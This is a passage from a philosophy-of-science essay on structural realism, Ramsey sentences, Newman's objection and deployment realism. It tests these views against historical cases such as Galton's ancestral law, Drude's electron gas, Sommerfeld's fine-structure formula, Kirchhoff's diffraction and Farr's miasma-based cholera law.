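| Ancestors | Whole generation's share, according to Galton | Each ancestor's share, according to Galton | Each ancestor's average share in modern genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parents | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 grandparents | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 8 great-grandparents | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

A child gets all its genes from its parents, and whatever comes from a grandparent comes through one of them. So the four grandparents together account for all of the child's genes, not just a quarter of them.

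But Galton's fractions still have a use. Stanford quotes the historian Robert Olby, who says that the law correctly describes averages in a large, freely breeding population not subject to selection. The law implies that if a grandparent departs from the average in some trait, the grandchildren will on average show one-eighth of that departure. According to Olby, Mendel's theory implies that one grandchild in eight will have the genes responsible, which gives the same average.

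Stanford concludes that it would be misleading to say geneticists have kept the mathematical structure of Galton's theory. Galton's fractions can be found in modern genetics, but not as a basic or even an important feature of inheritance. If that counts as retention, Stanford argues, the structural realist is promising only that today's equations will be recoverable "in some way, somewhere, somehow" from future science.

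A structural realist could reply that Galton's equation is true of averages and that his mistake was to read the fractions as portions of hereditary material. This seems right, but it means that more than the equation mattered. Fresnel misread his equations too, since he took R and T to be ratios of ether movements. But the quantities in his equations still have most of the roles he gave them. Their squares still give the energy, and waves still reinforce or cancel one another according to their amplitudes. Galton's fractions have lost their role, because we can't add them up to get what the child inherited. So whether structure has survived depends on how an equation connects with the rest of the theory, as well as on whether the same symbols appear in a later textbook.

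### Can we separate structure from nature?

Worrall's view requires a distinction between what a thing is and how it is related to other things. A simple example makes this look easy. A weight on a spring and a current in a circuit can obey the same equation, in which some quantity x swings back and forth:

a d²x/dt² = −bx

For the spring, x is the distance of the weight from its resting place, a is the weight's mass and b is the spring's stiffness. For the circuit, x is an electric charge, and a and b describe the coil and the capacitor. Someone who knew only the equation would know the system's structure but not its nature. They could predict the rhythm of the swings without knowing whether a weight was moving or a current was flowing.

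Psillos objects that there is no such line between structure and nature. When physicists say what something is, they describe its properties and the laws it obeys, which leaves nothing further to be its "nature". On a closer look, the example supports him. A weight falls if we cut the spring, and a current deflects a compass needle, so we could tell them apart by learning more equations. What we called their nature turns out to be more structure. On this view, someone who learns the equations of light has already learned something about what light is.

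The structural realist can answer that "nature" means the picture scientists attach to the equations, such as Fresnel's solid ether. But that picture has mathematical consequences too. An elastic solid can normally carry waves that vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound does, and it can't tear at the surface of a piece of glass. Green turned these properties into equations, and physicists dropped these equations even though they were as much about structure as Fresnel's.

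Stanford finds the same problem in biology. The German biologist August Weismann held that different cells in a growing embryo receive different parts of its hereditary material. This was false, since nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes. Yet his claim seems to be about the structure of inheritance and development, and Stanford asks what would stop us from counting it as structural. If we can decide only by intuition, he says, we should be no more confident in a structural claim than we are that it really is structural.

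Psillos also argues that physicists kept more from Fresnel than his equations, including the conservation of energy and the idea that light vibrates at right angles to its path. Worrall can call these structural too, but then it is hard to say how his view differs from Psillos's. In *Reconsidering Structural Realism*, McArthur (2003) concludes that neither is entirely right, though he agrees with Psillos that realism about a theory need not be all or nothing.

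Someone in 1840 who was advised to believe a theory's structure would still have needed a reason to choose between Fresnel's equations and Green's. A good reason to prefer Fresnel's was that they gave the right amount of reflected light for both vibrations, while Green's did so for only one. That is the deployment realist's reason, and it would apply equally to a successful claim that nobody would call structural. Worrall may still be right that claims passing this test are usually about relations, but he needs the test to say which relations to believe.

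## Does knowledge of structure amount to more than correct predictions?

Worrall did not define structure exactly in his 1989 paper. He gave equations as examples, but no general rule for separating a theory's claims about structure from its other claims. He and Elie Zahar later adopted such a rule from logic. The rule makes structural realism precise enough to test, but an objection from 1928 suggests that the precise version adds very little to the claim that a theory's predictions are correct.

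### Ramsey sentences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the method in 1929. We divide a theory's terms into observational and theoretical ones, replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there is something such that" in front. The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence.

Take a theory of two sentences:

1. All rubbed amber is electrified.
2. Everything electrified attracts chaff.

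Anyone can see that a piece of amber has been rubbed or that it attracts chaff, so "electrified" is the only theoretical term. If R stands for "is rubbed amber", E for "is electrified" and A for "attracts chaff", the theory is

∀x(Rx → Ex) and ∀x(Ex → Ax)

and its Ramsey sentence is

∃P [∀x(Rx → Px) and ∀x(Px → Ax)]

In words, there is some property that all rubbed amber has, and everything with that property attracts chaff. This yields the same prediction as the original theory, that rubbed amber attracts chaff. But we have to join the two sentences before replacing "electrified". If we replaced it in each sentence separately, the property that rubbed amber has could differ from the one that makes things attract chaff, and the prediction would not follow.

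The American philosopher Grover Maxwell used Ramsey sentences in papers such as *Structural realism and the meaning of theoretical terms* (1970). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to explain how we can know about things we never perceive. Following Bertrand Russell, he answered that we know them by description, much as a detective can know that one person committed two burglaries without knowing who it was. A Ramsey sentence still states that unobservable things exist.

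Worrall and Zahar held that a theory's Ramsey sentence contains everything we can learn from the theory. This fits Poincaré's view rather well, since he thought that Fresnel's equations still express "such and such a relation between some thing and some other thing", which is almost a Ramsey sentence.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that all we know of the world beyond our perceptions is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He began with Russell's definition, that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related things in one always correspond to related things in the other. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as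 the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Suppose the unobservable part of the world consists of three particles, a, b and c, which according to some theory all differ in mass. The relation "heavier than" then puts them in order. If we can know only structure, the most we can claim is that some relation puts the three particles in order.

Even if the theory is false and all three have the same mass, the structural claim is still true. In the logic that Russell used, a relation is just a set of pairs, so the set containing only (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c) is a relation, and it puts a first, b second and c third.

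The same method works for any other pattern. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or exclude each pair. That makes 2⁹ = 512 relations, six of which put the particles in order. Whatever pattern a theory describes for three objects, at least one of the 512 has it. So the structural claim could be false only if the theory required a different number of objects.

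Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains. He thought this was plainly wrong, because scientists discover structure. He compared matter with the London Underground, which we can best describe with a plan of each station and then a map that shows each station as a dot. Whether matter consists of atoms is a structural question of this kind, and he thought we had to settle it with evidence rather than by counting alone.

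Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, reprinted in Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, in which he called his own statements "either false or trivial". He added that a claim about the number of things would be less trivial if that number were finite. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, goes further and argues that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative. But a realist presumably hoped to learn more about electrons than the minimum number of things that exist.

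### From structure to empirical adequacy

Unlike Russell's claim, a Ramsey sentence contains observational terms. Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in 1985, argued that this difference matters little.

The amber theory shows why. Suppose that rubbed amber always attracts chaff, but there is no such property as being electrified. The Ramsey sentence is still true, because all rubbed amber has the property of being rubbed amber, and everything with that property attracts chaff. So the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if rubbed amber always attracts chaff.

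Suppose a more complicated theory has a model, made of numbers for example, whose observable part matches everything observable in the world. If there are enough unobservable objects, we can pair each number in the rest of the model with one of them and copy the relations among the numbers onto the objects. These relations make the Ramsey sentence true, however badly the original theory described the objects. Ketland proved in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model of this kind with the right number of objects.

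His own example is a theory in which the instants of time are ordered like the real numbers. Its Ramsey sentence states only that some relation orders some things like the real numbers. If the world contains enough things, this sentence is true whether or not time is continuous. Ketland calls the result "physics without physics".

A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. Van Fraassen thinks we need only believe that a theory is empirically adequate. Someone who believes only a theory's Ramsey sentence seems to believe that the theory is empirically adequate, plus a claim about how many things there are, although structural realism was supposed to go further.

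Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that Newman's objection works only against a structuralist who gives up observational terms as well. He uses a toy theory of the same form as the amber theory to show that its Ramsey sentence is not trivial, since an experiment could refute it. The Ramsey sentence also goes beyond the evidence, because no number of observed cases entails that all rubbed amber attracts chaff. Zahar says that if critics include this generalisation in the theory's observational content, they are saying only that the Ramsey sentence follows from itself.

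This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't separate Zahar from van Fraassen. Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including those that nobody has observed, so when van Fraassen accepts the amber theory, he also believes that all rubbed amber attracts chaff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall and Zahar grant that the Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content and hold that this is enough for a form of realism. It is hard to see why, since someone who believes in electrification and someone who denies it could both accept the theory's Ramsey sentence.

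The result also makes it too easy to answer the pessimistic meta-induction. Ketland cites a proof by Jane English that the Ramsey sentences of empirically adequate theories can't contradict one another. So if a theory with an ether and a theory without one both got everything observable right, their Ramsey sentences would be compatible. The structural realist wouldn't have to give up any claim when scientists replaced the ether theory, but only because its Ramsey sentence had never committed anyone to an ether.

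Ordinary realists seem to be in a better position because they take "heavier than" to refer to a particular relation. They can therefore say that the arbitrary pairs are not what the words mean. Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument against some forms of realism in general, but Demopoulos and Friedman could not find a clear statement of how Newman's point would apply to all of them.

### Which relations count?

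Newman anticipated the obvious reply that scientists don't have arbitrary lists of pairs in mind when they talk about relations. He considered excluding "fictitious" relations, which are nothing more than the list of pairs they hold between, and allowing only "real" ones. But real relations are also easy to find. Once we have named the particles a, b and c, the relation "has a name earlier in the alphabet" puts them in order and is more than a list. Newman argued that requiring "important" relations doesn't help either, because we can't compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

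Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in 1928 and proposed treating "founded" relations, roughly natural ones that we can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman think it absurd to count this as logic. More recent philosophers are more willing to say that some properties, such as mass and charge, are natural and that most groupings of objects are not. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested in 2006 that this distinction could rescue the Ramsey sentence from the difficulty.

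The restriction gives the structural claim some content. If our three particles are alike in every natural respect, no natural relation orders them. But we would have to know that an unobservable relation is natural, and its naturalness is not a fact about its pattern. Demopoulos also objects that theories make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

Anyone who adopted structural realism because of the history of science faces a further problem. Fresnel's ether had to carry waves and have the density and stiffness of an elastic solid. If the Ramsey sentence of his whole theory requires something natural that does all this, it is probably false, since nothing does. The structural realist could drop the claims about the solid and keep the rest, but Ramsey's method gives no way to decide which claims to drop. So on the undemanding reading the Ramsey sentence survives a change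 of theory but conveys very little, and on the demanding reading the history counts against it again. The philosopher Mark Newman is more hopeful, and argues in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (2005) that Pierre Cruse and David Papineau's version of Ramsey sentence realism avoids five problems with Worrall's account.

Another reply keeps more of the theory's vocabulary. Cruse, and Melia and Saatsi, argue that we already understand words such as "extended" and "heavier", which apply to tables as well as particles, so we needn't replace them with variables. The claim that the three particles differ in mass then keeps its meaning, and is false if their masses are equal. Ketland's proof doesn't cover this case, because he replaces such mixed terms too. Demopoulos answers that, even so, the Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about how many things there are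 to what the remaining vocabulary expresses. He may be right, but the remaining vocabulary now describes particles, about which van Fraassen would suspend judgement.

Russell could not easily accept this, since he had argued from the nature of perception that we know only structure. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson 2017) reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. Worrall can accept the reply more easily, because he reached his view from the history of science and has no particular reason to doubt that "faster" means the same for light as for cannonballs. But we also understand "solid" and "fluid" from everyday things, and the theories that the ether was a solid and heat a fluid are two of the best-known failures in the debate. Keeping mixed terms lets structural realists make substantive claims about unobservables,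 but it also brings back claims of the kind that scientists abandoned.

Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". The amber sentence would then mean that there is a property that rubbed amber must have, by physical law, and that anything with this property must attract chaff. This still doesn't require a hidden property. If it is a law that rubbed amber attracts chaff, the property can again be that of being rubbed amber. We would know a law about observable things, which is more than van Fraassen accepts but less than most realists want. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution works only if we also restrict which properties and relations count, a restriction they had hoped to avoid.

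### Is structure all there is?

James Ladyman argued in 1998 that Ramsey sentences don't help with theory change, because they are about the same entities as the original theory, without naming them. He proposed ontic structural realism instead, and he and Steven French are its best-known defenders. In its strongest form, there are no individual objects, only relations. In the moderate form of Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam, objects exist but have no properties apart from their relations, and neither objects nor relations are more basic.

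Much of the case for ontic structural realism comes from quantum mechanics. The two electrons in a helium atom's lowest energy state have the same mass, charge and distribution in space. Their spins are opposite in whatever direction we choose, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own. So nothing that physics attributes to one distinguishes it from the other. French and Michael Redhead pointed out in 1988 that we can either deny that the electrons are individuals or say that something undetectable makes each one the individual it is. Ladyman and French think a realist shouldn't have to choose, since physics describes the relations either way. Anjan Chakravartty replies that the same choice arises for everyday objects, so it can't show much about electrons.

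Chakravartty also makes the most common objection, that there can't be relations without things to relate. Defenders sometimes answer that the related things may turn out to be structures themselves, with no bottom level. The moderate form doesn't need this answer. Van Fraassen worries that the strong form, by removing objects, leaves nothing to distinguish physical structure from mathematical structure.

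Ladyman and Don Ross say that Newman's problem doesn't arise for ontic structural realism, because they don't treat relations as sets of pairs. Newman started with a collection of objects and grouped them to produce the relation he wanted. We can't do that if the objects depend on the relations. Ladyman and French are also concerned with a particular sort of relation, which they call modal structure. It covers what does happen, what must happen, and what would happen in other circumstances.

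This does block Newman's construction. But the main reason seems to be the appeal to modal relations, which an epistemic structural realist could also make without denying that there are objects. Either kind of structural realist would still have to explain how we know that an unobservable relation is modal and not just a convenient grouping.

Modal structure survives some changes of theory. Newton used the Earth's tidal pull to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. General relativity describes gravity quite differently, but physicists still accept the explanation and what it implies about how the Moon would behave in other circumstances. So they have kept more than a record of correct predictions. However, this doesn't favour the ontic version, because both theories also include the Moon and the Earth. The historical cases suggest that we are better at finding out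 how things are related than what they are, and that could be true even in a world full of objects.

Ontic structural realism depends mainly on quantum mechanics, which is awkward for a reply to the pessimistic meta-induction. A pessimist will say that physicists may replace quantum mechanics too, and that its successor may treat particles as individuals. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics already gives each particle a definite position, which could be enough to tell the particles apart.

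Stemeroff (2022), in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, doubts that theory change supports either Worrall's view or that of Ladyman and Ross. An equation for a thrown ball describes a path only if we have an account of the space the ball moves through and of where we are measuring from. Physicists may change that account even when they keep the equation. If we read today's account back into the old theory, we may be creating the continuity we claim to have found. This warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that all continuity is created in this way. Fresnel, for example, could compare his amplitudes with the measured brightness of reflected light without using Maxwell's theory.

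### Does deployment realism lead to structural realism?

Vickers's rule, which Alai modified, is to believe only the weakest claim that is enough to derive a successful prediction. Vickers allowed that this claim might be about structure alone.

The amber theory shows how this could happen. The claim that rubbed amber is electrified helps us make the prediction, but we need only the weaker claim that it has some property that makes things attract chaff. If we should believe only the weakest sufficient claim, we should give up electrification and believe the Ramsey sentence. Newman's objection then reduces that sentence to the generalisation that rubbed amber attracts chaff. Deployment realism would have turned into structural realism, which would have turned into van Fraassen's view.

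Alai denies that his rule leads to Ramsey sentences. He replaces "force" and "mass" in Newton's law of gravity with variables. This leaves only the claim that some quantities are related by a certain formula, and we can't predict Neptune from that. This is correct, but for the same reason that we had to join the two sentences about amber. "Force" also appears in Newton's laws of motion, and if we replace it in only one place we lose the connection. Alai accepts that a longer Ramsey sentence, with the other laws included, might yield the prediction. It must, since a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences.

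He has three further answers. The first is that the long sentence still asserts that something unobservable exists. That is true of its wording, but Newman's point was that such an assertion requires very little of the world. The second is that the sentence may be too complicated to write out, but this practical difficulty doesn't affect what the evidence supports. The third is that realists may have reasons to believe more than the success of a prediction supports. That may be right, but then something besides predictive success has to justify the extra belief.

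A stronger answer might be that a Ramsey sentence is not a genuine part of the theory it comes from. On Yablo's definition, whatever would make a part true must follow from something that would make the whole true. Amber's having a magnetic property could make the amber sentence true, but its having that property doesn't follow from its being electrified. But Alai can't use this answer without giving up some of his own solutions. For example, facts about atomic number make his weaker version of Mendeleev's law true, and those facts don't follow from anything about atomic weight. Similarly, he replaces the vibrating ether with "a vibrating medium", and for caloric he speaks of heat "whatever it consists in".

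Alai's treatment of Kepler goes furthest in this direction. He first weakens Kepler's claim that the Sun pushes the planets sideways to the claim that it exerts some kind of force on them, which Newton could accept. Since general relativity has no gravitational force, he weakens the claim again, saying only that the Sun produces an effect that diminishes with distance and that the planets' speeds depend on it. This is very close to Poincaré's view, because we know how the effect relates to other things but not what it is.

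Alai considers the worry that repeatedly weakening a theory's claims will leave only a description of what we observe. He replies that each new theory also adds claims about unobservables, as Newton added gravity and Einstein the curvature of space-time. This shows that scientists will always have a theory about unobservables, but the added claims are the newest ones, and no change of theory has tested them yet. The claim that has lasted from Kepler to Einstein is the thin one about an effect of the Sun.

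Even that claim is stronger than a strict reading of the rule allows. To calculate the planets' speeds, we need a formula that connects speed with distance, but it doesn't matter whether the Sun causes anything. If we keep only what the derivation requires, we should also drop the claim that the Sun is a cause, and van Fraassen could accept what remains.

The no-miracles argument gives a reason to stop sooner, because it is about what explains a successful prediction, and we can derive a prediction from a claim that doesn't explain it. Alai gives an example in reply to a different objection. From the claim that an atoll is dangerously radioactive, we can predict that a man who lands there will die. We can make the same prediction from the claim that if he lands there he will die, but this doesn't explain his death. Newman's arbitrary pairs fail in the same way. We can define a relation among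 unobservable objects to make the predictions come out right, but a relation defined for that purpose doesn't explain why they succeeded.

If deployment realists ask for the weakest claim that explains a success, they can still believe that the Sun influences the planets and need not accept van Fraassen's empiricism. He would reply that we don't need to explain the success of theories in this way, so the realist still has to defend the no-miracles argument. But the weakest explanation will often describe something only by what it does. For example, it may be enough to say that something in rubbed amber attracts chaff, without saying what it is. In such cases deployment realists and structural realists believe much the same thing.

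If a theory has several kinds of success, a prediction may succeed only if the same thing has two different properties, as with Perrin's molecules. The deployment realist can then believe in a single thing with a certain charge, mass and spin, which is most of what physicists mean by an electron. A structural realist can call this structure too, but then knowing the structure of electrons includes much of what most people would call knowing what electrons are.

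## Which later cases are hardest for selective realism?

Fresnel's theory suits selective realists because physicists kept the claims that led to its prediction of the bright spot. Philosophers have since found theories whose successful predictions seem to have come from their false claims. The simplest example is a theory of metals in which two large errors cancelled.

### Drude's electrons

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is nearly the same for different metals at a given temperature. Ludvig Lorenz later showed that this ratio is proportional to the absolute temperature. Dividing the ratio by the temperature gives the Lorenz number, L, which is typically about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. At 0 °C it ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

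In 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron, the German physicist Paul Drude proposed that the electrons in a metal behave like a gas. They fly about freely, and now and then they collide with a fixed ion. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, sets out what follows. Let n be the number of electrons in a unit of volume, e and m the charge and mass of each, τ the average time between collisions, v² the average square of their speed and c their heat capacity per unit of volume. The electrical conductivity σ and the thermal conductivity κ are then

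σ = ne²τ/m

κ = v²τc/3

and dividing κ by σ and by the temperature T gives

L = mv²c / 3ne²T

The collision time has dropped out. For the speed and the heat capacity, Drude used the classical theory of gases, in which mv² = 3kT and c = 3nk/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The result is

L = (3/2)(k/e)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

This value is the same for every metal at every temperature, and is a little under half the measured value. Drude published a figure twice as large, which was closer to the measurement only because he had made a separate mistake in the derivation.

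In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld replaced Drude's gas with a quantum one. Two electrons can't occupy the same state, so they fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards, and those at the top move much faster than electrons in a classical gas would. Only the electrons near the top can take up heat, because the states just above the others are already full. At room temperature v² is therefore about 100 times as large as Drude thought, and c is about 100 times smaller. The two errors nearly cancel, and Sommerfeld's value is

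L = (π²/3)(k/e)² ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁸

Pizzochero points out that correcting only the speed would have made Drude's answer about 100 times too large, and correcting only the heat capacity would have made it about 100 times too small. So a theory can move closer to the truth and make much worse predictions.

A realist might reply that Drude's success was modest. Pizzochero stresses that Drude's figure differs from the measured one by less than 0.00000002 units, but the measured figure is itself only 0.000000024. Still, Drude explained why the ratio is about the same for all metals and proportional to the temperature, and he used neither fact to build the theory.

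Part of his explanation also survives. Sommerfeld agreed that the same electrons carry both the charge and the heat, which is why the collision time drops out, and the general equation for L still holds. A deployment realist can credit Drude with both of these points. But to get a number from that equation, or to show that the number is the same for all metals, we need v² and c, and Drude was badly wrong about both values. As with Carnot's engine, we could replace his two premises with a weaker claim they jointly entail, in this case that the product of the two values is about right. But Carnot's premises yielded an important law, whereas this claim about a product explains very little.

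Both of Drude's errors come from treating the electrons as a classical gas, and both depend on the same ratio, the energy of the fastest electrons divided by kT. His v² was too small by roughly this ratio and his c too large by roughly the same ratio, so it is not pure chance that the errors cancel in any ordinary metal. Once the ratio cancels, the units allow only a pure number multiplied by (k/e)². This explains Drude's success quite well, but it does not show that he was nearly right about electrons, which is the explanation a deployment realist wants.

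Structural realists do little better. Drude thought that v² rises with temperature while c stays the same, but in Sommerfeld's theory c rises and v² stays the same. Physicists did not keep the relations Drude used to derive his number, though Pizzochero allows that someone may yet find enough shared structure.

Realists can guard against cancelling errors by checking the ingredients of a prediction separately. If each atom contributes one electron to Drude's gas, a metal should have about one and a half times the heat capacity of an insulator with the same number of atoms. Measurements showed no such difference, so there was already evidence against one of Drude's two values, despite the apparent support from the Lorenz number.

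### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Sommerfeld had an even more surprising success in 1916. Bohr's permitted orbits had accounted for the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found in 1887 that some spectral lines are really several lines very close together. Physicists call this the fine structure.

Sommerfeld allowed the orbits to be ellipses. He described each orbit by two whole numbers, n, which fixes the energy in Bohr's theory, and k, which measures the orbit's angular momentum and runs from 1 to n. He then applied special relativity. An electron on a long, narrow ellipse speeds up as it passes the nucleus, which increases its mass, and as a result the whole ellipse slowly turns. This shifts the energy slightly, to

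E ≈ −(R/n²)[1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where R is 13.6 electronvolts and α is about 1/137. When n is 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by Rα²/16, or about 0.000045 electronvolts. This splits hydrogen's red line, at 656 nanometres, into two main parts roughly 0.015 nanometres apart.

Modern physics has no such orbits. Textbooks attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, an angular momentum it has even when it isn't orbiting anything. Nobody proposed spin until 1925. Yet when Paul Dirac combined quantum mechanics with relativity in 1928, he derived exactly Sommerfeld's formula. The physicist Ralph Kronig called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

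Vickers, in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, thought it "almost certainly impossible" to explain this success by the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions. His defence of Bohr had relied on the Balmer formula, a known rule for the main lines of hydrogen that left less for the orbits to explain, but there was no such rule for the fine structure.

A realist could question how good the success was. To get from energies to spectral lines, we need to know which jumps between energies occur. According to Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, physicists considered six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926. These differed only in which jumps they allowed, and none fitted the spectrum perfectly. But leading physicists thought the agreement was easily good enough, and overruling them only in a case where we know the theory failed would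 be suspiciously convenient for a realist.

Many physicists explain the success of Sommerfeld's formula as the result of two errors that cancelled. Treating the electron as a wave but ignoring its spin changes the whole number k in the formula to a whole number plus a half. Spin then adds or subtracts another half, which makes it whole again. Stefan Keppeler worked this out in detail in 2003. As in Drude's case, correcting only one error would have spoiled the prediction. If Sommerfeld had known about the waves but not the spin, his two values of k for n = 2 would have been 1/2 and 3/2. The term n/k would then have been 4 and 4/3 instead of 2 and 1, and the gap between the energies would have been 8/3 times the correct size.

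By 2018 Vickers had changed his mind. He first considers the theory without relativity. We can write Schrödinger's equation for the electron as a standard equation of classical mechanics with one extra term. Neither dropping that term nor adding the halves changes hydrogen's energies, so Sommerfeld's classical mechanics introduced no error here that needed cancelling.

Vickers then argues that the turning of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's. Each supplies the angular momentum needed for conservation, and each followed from making the theory agree with relativity rather than from a separate assumption. Lawrence Biedenharn had shown in 1983 how close the parallel is. Describing the atom from a viewpoint that turns with Sommerfeld's ellipse makes the turning disappear, and a matching step in Dirac's theory makes the spin disappear. Vickers concludes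 that Sommerfeld succeeded because his theory had enough of the right structure. He thinks Keppeler's cancellation belongs to an approximation between classical and quantum physics, because in Dirac's full theory we can't take out the spin and see what is left.

Biedenharn's parallel is good evidence that the agreement was not a fluke. Sommerfeld was also right that relativity matters, that the nucleus attracts the electron with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and that angular momentum comes in fixed steps. But the structure the two theories share is very abstract. Even k measures different things in the two theories. In hydrogen's lowest state, Sommerfeld's electron has one unit of angular momentum from orbiting the nucleus, whereas in modern physics it has none from orbital motion and half a unit from spin.

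The case is hard for deployment realists because Sommerfeld's derivation relied on the orbits. Structural realists can answer it, but only if Sommerfeld did not hit on the right structure by luck. If he did, they have explained the formula's success by appealing to another coincidence. Vickers admits that he has not said exactly what a realist in 1916 should have believed. He also thinks that Sommerfeld's success should have raised people's confidence in the orbits somewhat, and their confidence in the mathematical structure much more.

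### Kirchhoff's flat wave

In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated how light spreads after passing through a hole in a screen. He had proved that we can find the strength of the light at any point from its strength, and how quickly that strength changes, on a surface surrounding the point. To use this result he needed to know what the light does at the screen, and he made two assumptions:

1. In the hole, the light is just as it would be if there were no screen.
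2. Immediately behind the solid part of the screen, the wave and its rate of change are both zero.

The resulting formula is very accurate. For light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, it gives a bright band 10 millimetres wide on a wall one metre away. The next band on each side is about 5% as bright at its peak. Fresnel's method gives nearly the same pattern, but Kirchhoff derived his formula, which physicists still use, from the wave equation.

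Saatsi and Vickers (2011) point out in *Miraculous Success?* that Kirchhoff's assumptions contradict each other. If a wave and its rate of change are both zero on part of a surface, the wave has to be zero everywhere, so there could be no light in the hole either. Henri Poincaré noticed in 1892 that Kirchhoff's formula does not reproduce the values Kirchhoff had assumed at the screen.

Kirchhoff's account of the light in the hole is a bigger problem for realists than the contradiction in his assumptions. In 1966 Erich Marchand and Emil Wolf derived exactly the same formula from consistent assumptions by including light scattered from the edges of the hole, but their account of the light in the hole is nothing like Kirchhoff's. Maxwell's equations also contradict his account. For a long slit in a very thin, perfectly conducting screen, and light whose electric field points along the slit,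 the field's strength rises and falls repeatedly across the opening, whereas Kirchhoff assumed it was the same all the way across.

The physicist Geoffrey Brooker found out why this mistake does so little harm. The difference between the true wave and Kirchhoff's is a ripple that repeats about once every wavelength. A ripple that repeats over a distance p sends light off at an angle θ, where

sin θ = λ/p

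and λ is the wavelength. If p equals λ, the angle is 90°, so the light would have to travel along the screen and would never reach the wall. If the ripple had repeated every two wavelengths, it would have sent light off at 30°, and Kirchhoff's formula would have missed it. "Nature has been unusually kind to us," Brooker wrote.

A selective realist can't blame the ether for Kirchhoff's mistake, because Kirchhoff was wrong about the strength of the wave, whether or not it travels through an ether. Saatsi and Vickers also find no structure common to his flat wave and the rippled one, and no limit in which one becomes the other.

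Vickers's later test looks for a weaker claim that would still give the prediction, and Kirchhoff's assumption entails one: if we ignore ripples of about a wavelength or shorter, the light in the hole is as it would be without a screen. This claim is roughly true, and a slightly different derivation gets the pattern on the wall from it. But the longer ripples are what determine the pattern, so the weaker claim does little more than restate the prediction. Deployment realists can use it to explain why nobody should have believed in the flat wave, but it leaves them with almost nothing to believe instead.

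Saatsi and Vickers conclude that realists should give up the view that truth explains every significant novel success, but not much more. Diffraction is unusual because many different arrangements of light in the hole produce the same pattern, and we have no reason to think that the evidence for atoms or genes is like that. This is plausible, although they admit that it is hard to say in general which subjects are like diffraction.

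A realist can ask where a false assumption would lead to wrong predictions. Kirchhoff's formula works only at a distance of at least several wavelengths from a hole several wavelengths wide. The physicist Mielenz notes that it misdescribes the flow of energy near the hole. Someone who had measured only distant patterns, however accurately, had very little evidence about the light in the hole.

### Cholera and bad air

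Tulodziecki's example comes from medicine, where there are few equations to preserve. The zymotic theory was the leading account of epidemic disease in Britain from the 1840s to the 1870s. According to this theory, rotting matter gives off organic particles, or miasma, which people breathe in. The particles start a process like fermentation in the blood, which causes cholera, typhus and other diseases. William Farr, who ran statistics at the General Register Office, coined the word "zymotic" from the Greek word for fermentation. He and the chemist Justus Liebig thought the process was purely chemical and involved no living germs.

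Tulodziecki (2016) argues in *Against Selective Realism(s)* that the theory made several successful novel predictions. One was that the air would contain more organic matter where more people fell ill. The chemist Robert Angus Smith tested this by shaking distilled water in a bottle, changing the air up to 200 times, and then analysing the water. He found that levels of organic matter differed by a factor of about 22 between parts of town, and that the dirtiest air was in the Manchester districts with the highest death rates.

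Farr's best-known result concerned height. Miasma should be thickest beside a filthy river and thinner further up the hill. After the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, Farr found that the death rates C and C′ in two London districts, at heights of e and e′ feet above the Thames at high water, were related by

C = C′(e′ + 12.8)/(e + 12.8)

Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, gives his figures.

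| Height in feet | Cholera deaths per 10,000 by Farr's law | Actual deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Tulodziecki says these predictions depended on three claims: that matter from rotting material causes disease, that this matter hangs in the air, and that it reaches people through the air. She argues that none of the three can be weakened without losing the predictions, and that germ theory kept none of them. If so, a deployment realist in 1852 should have believed in miasma. Some infections spread through the air, but cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water and food.

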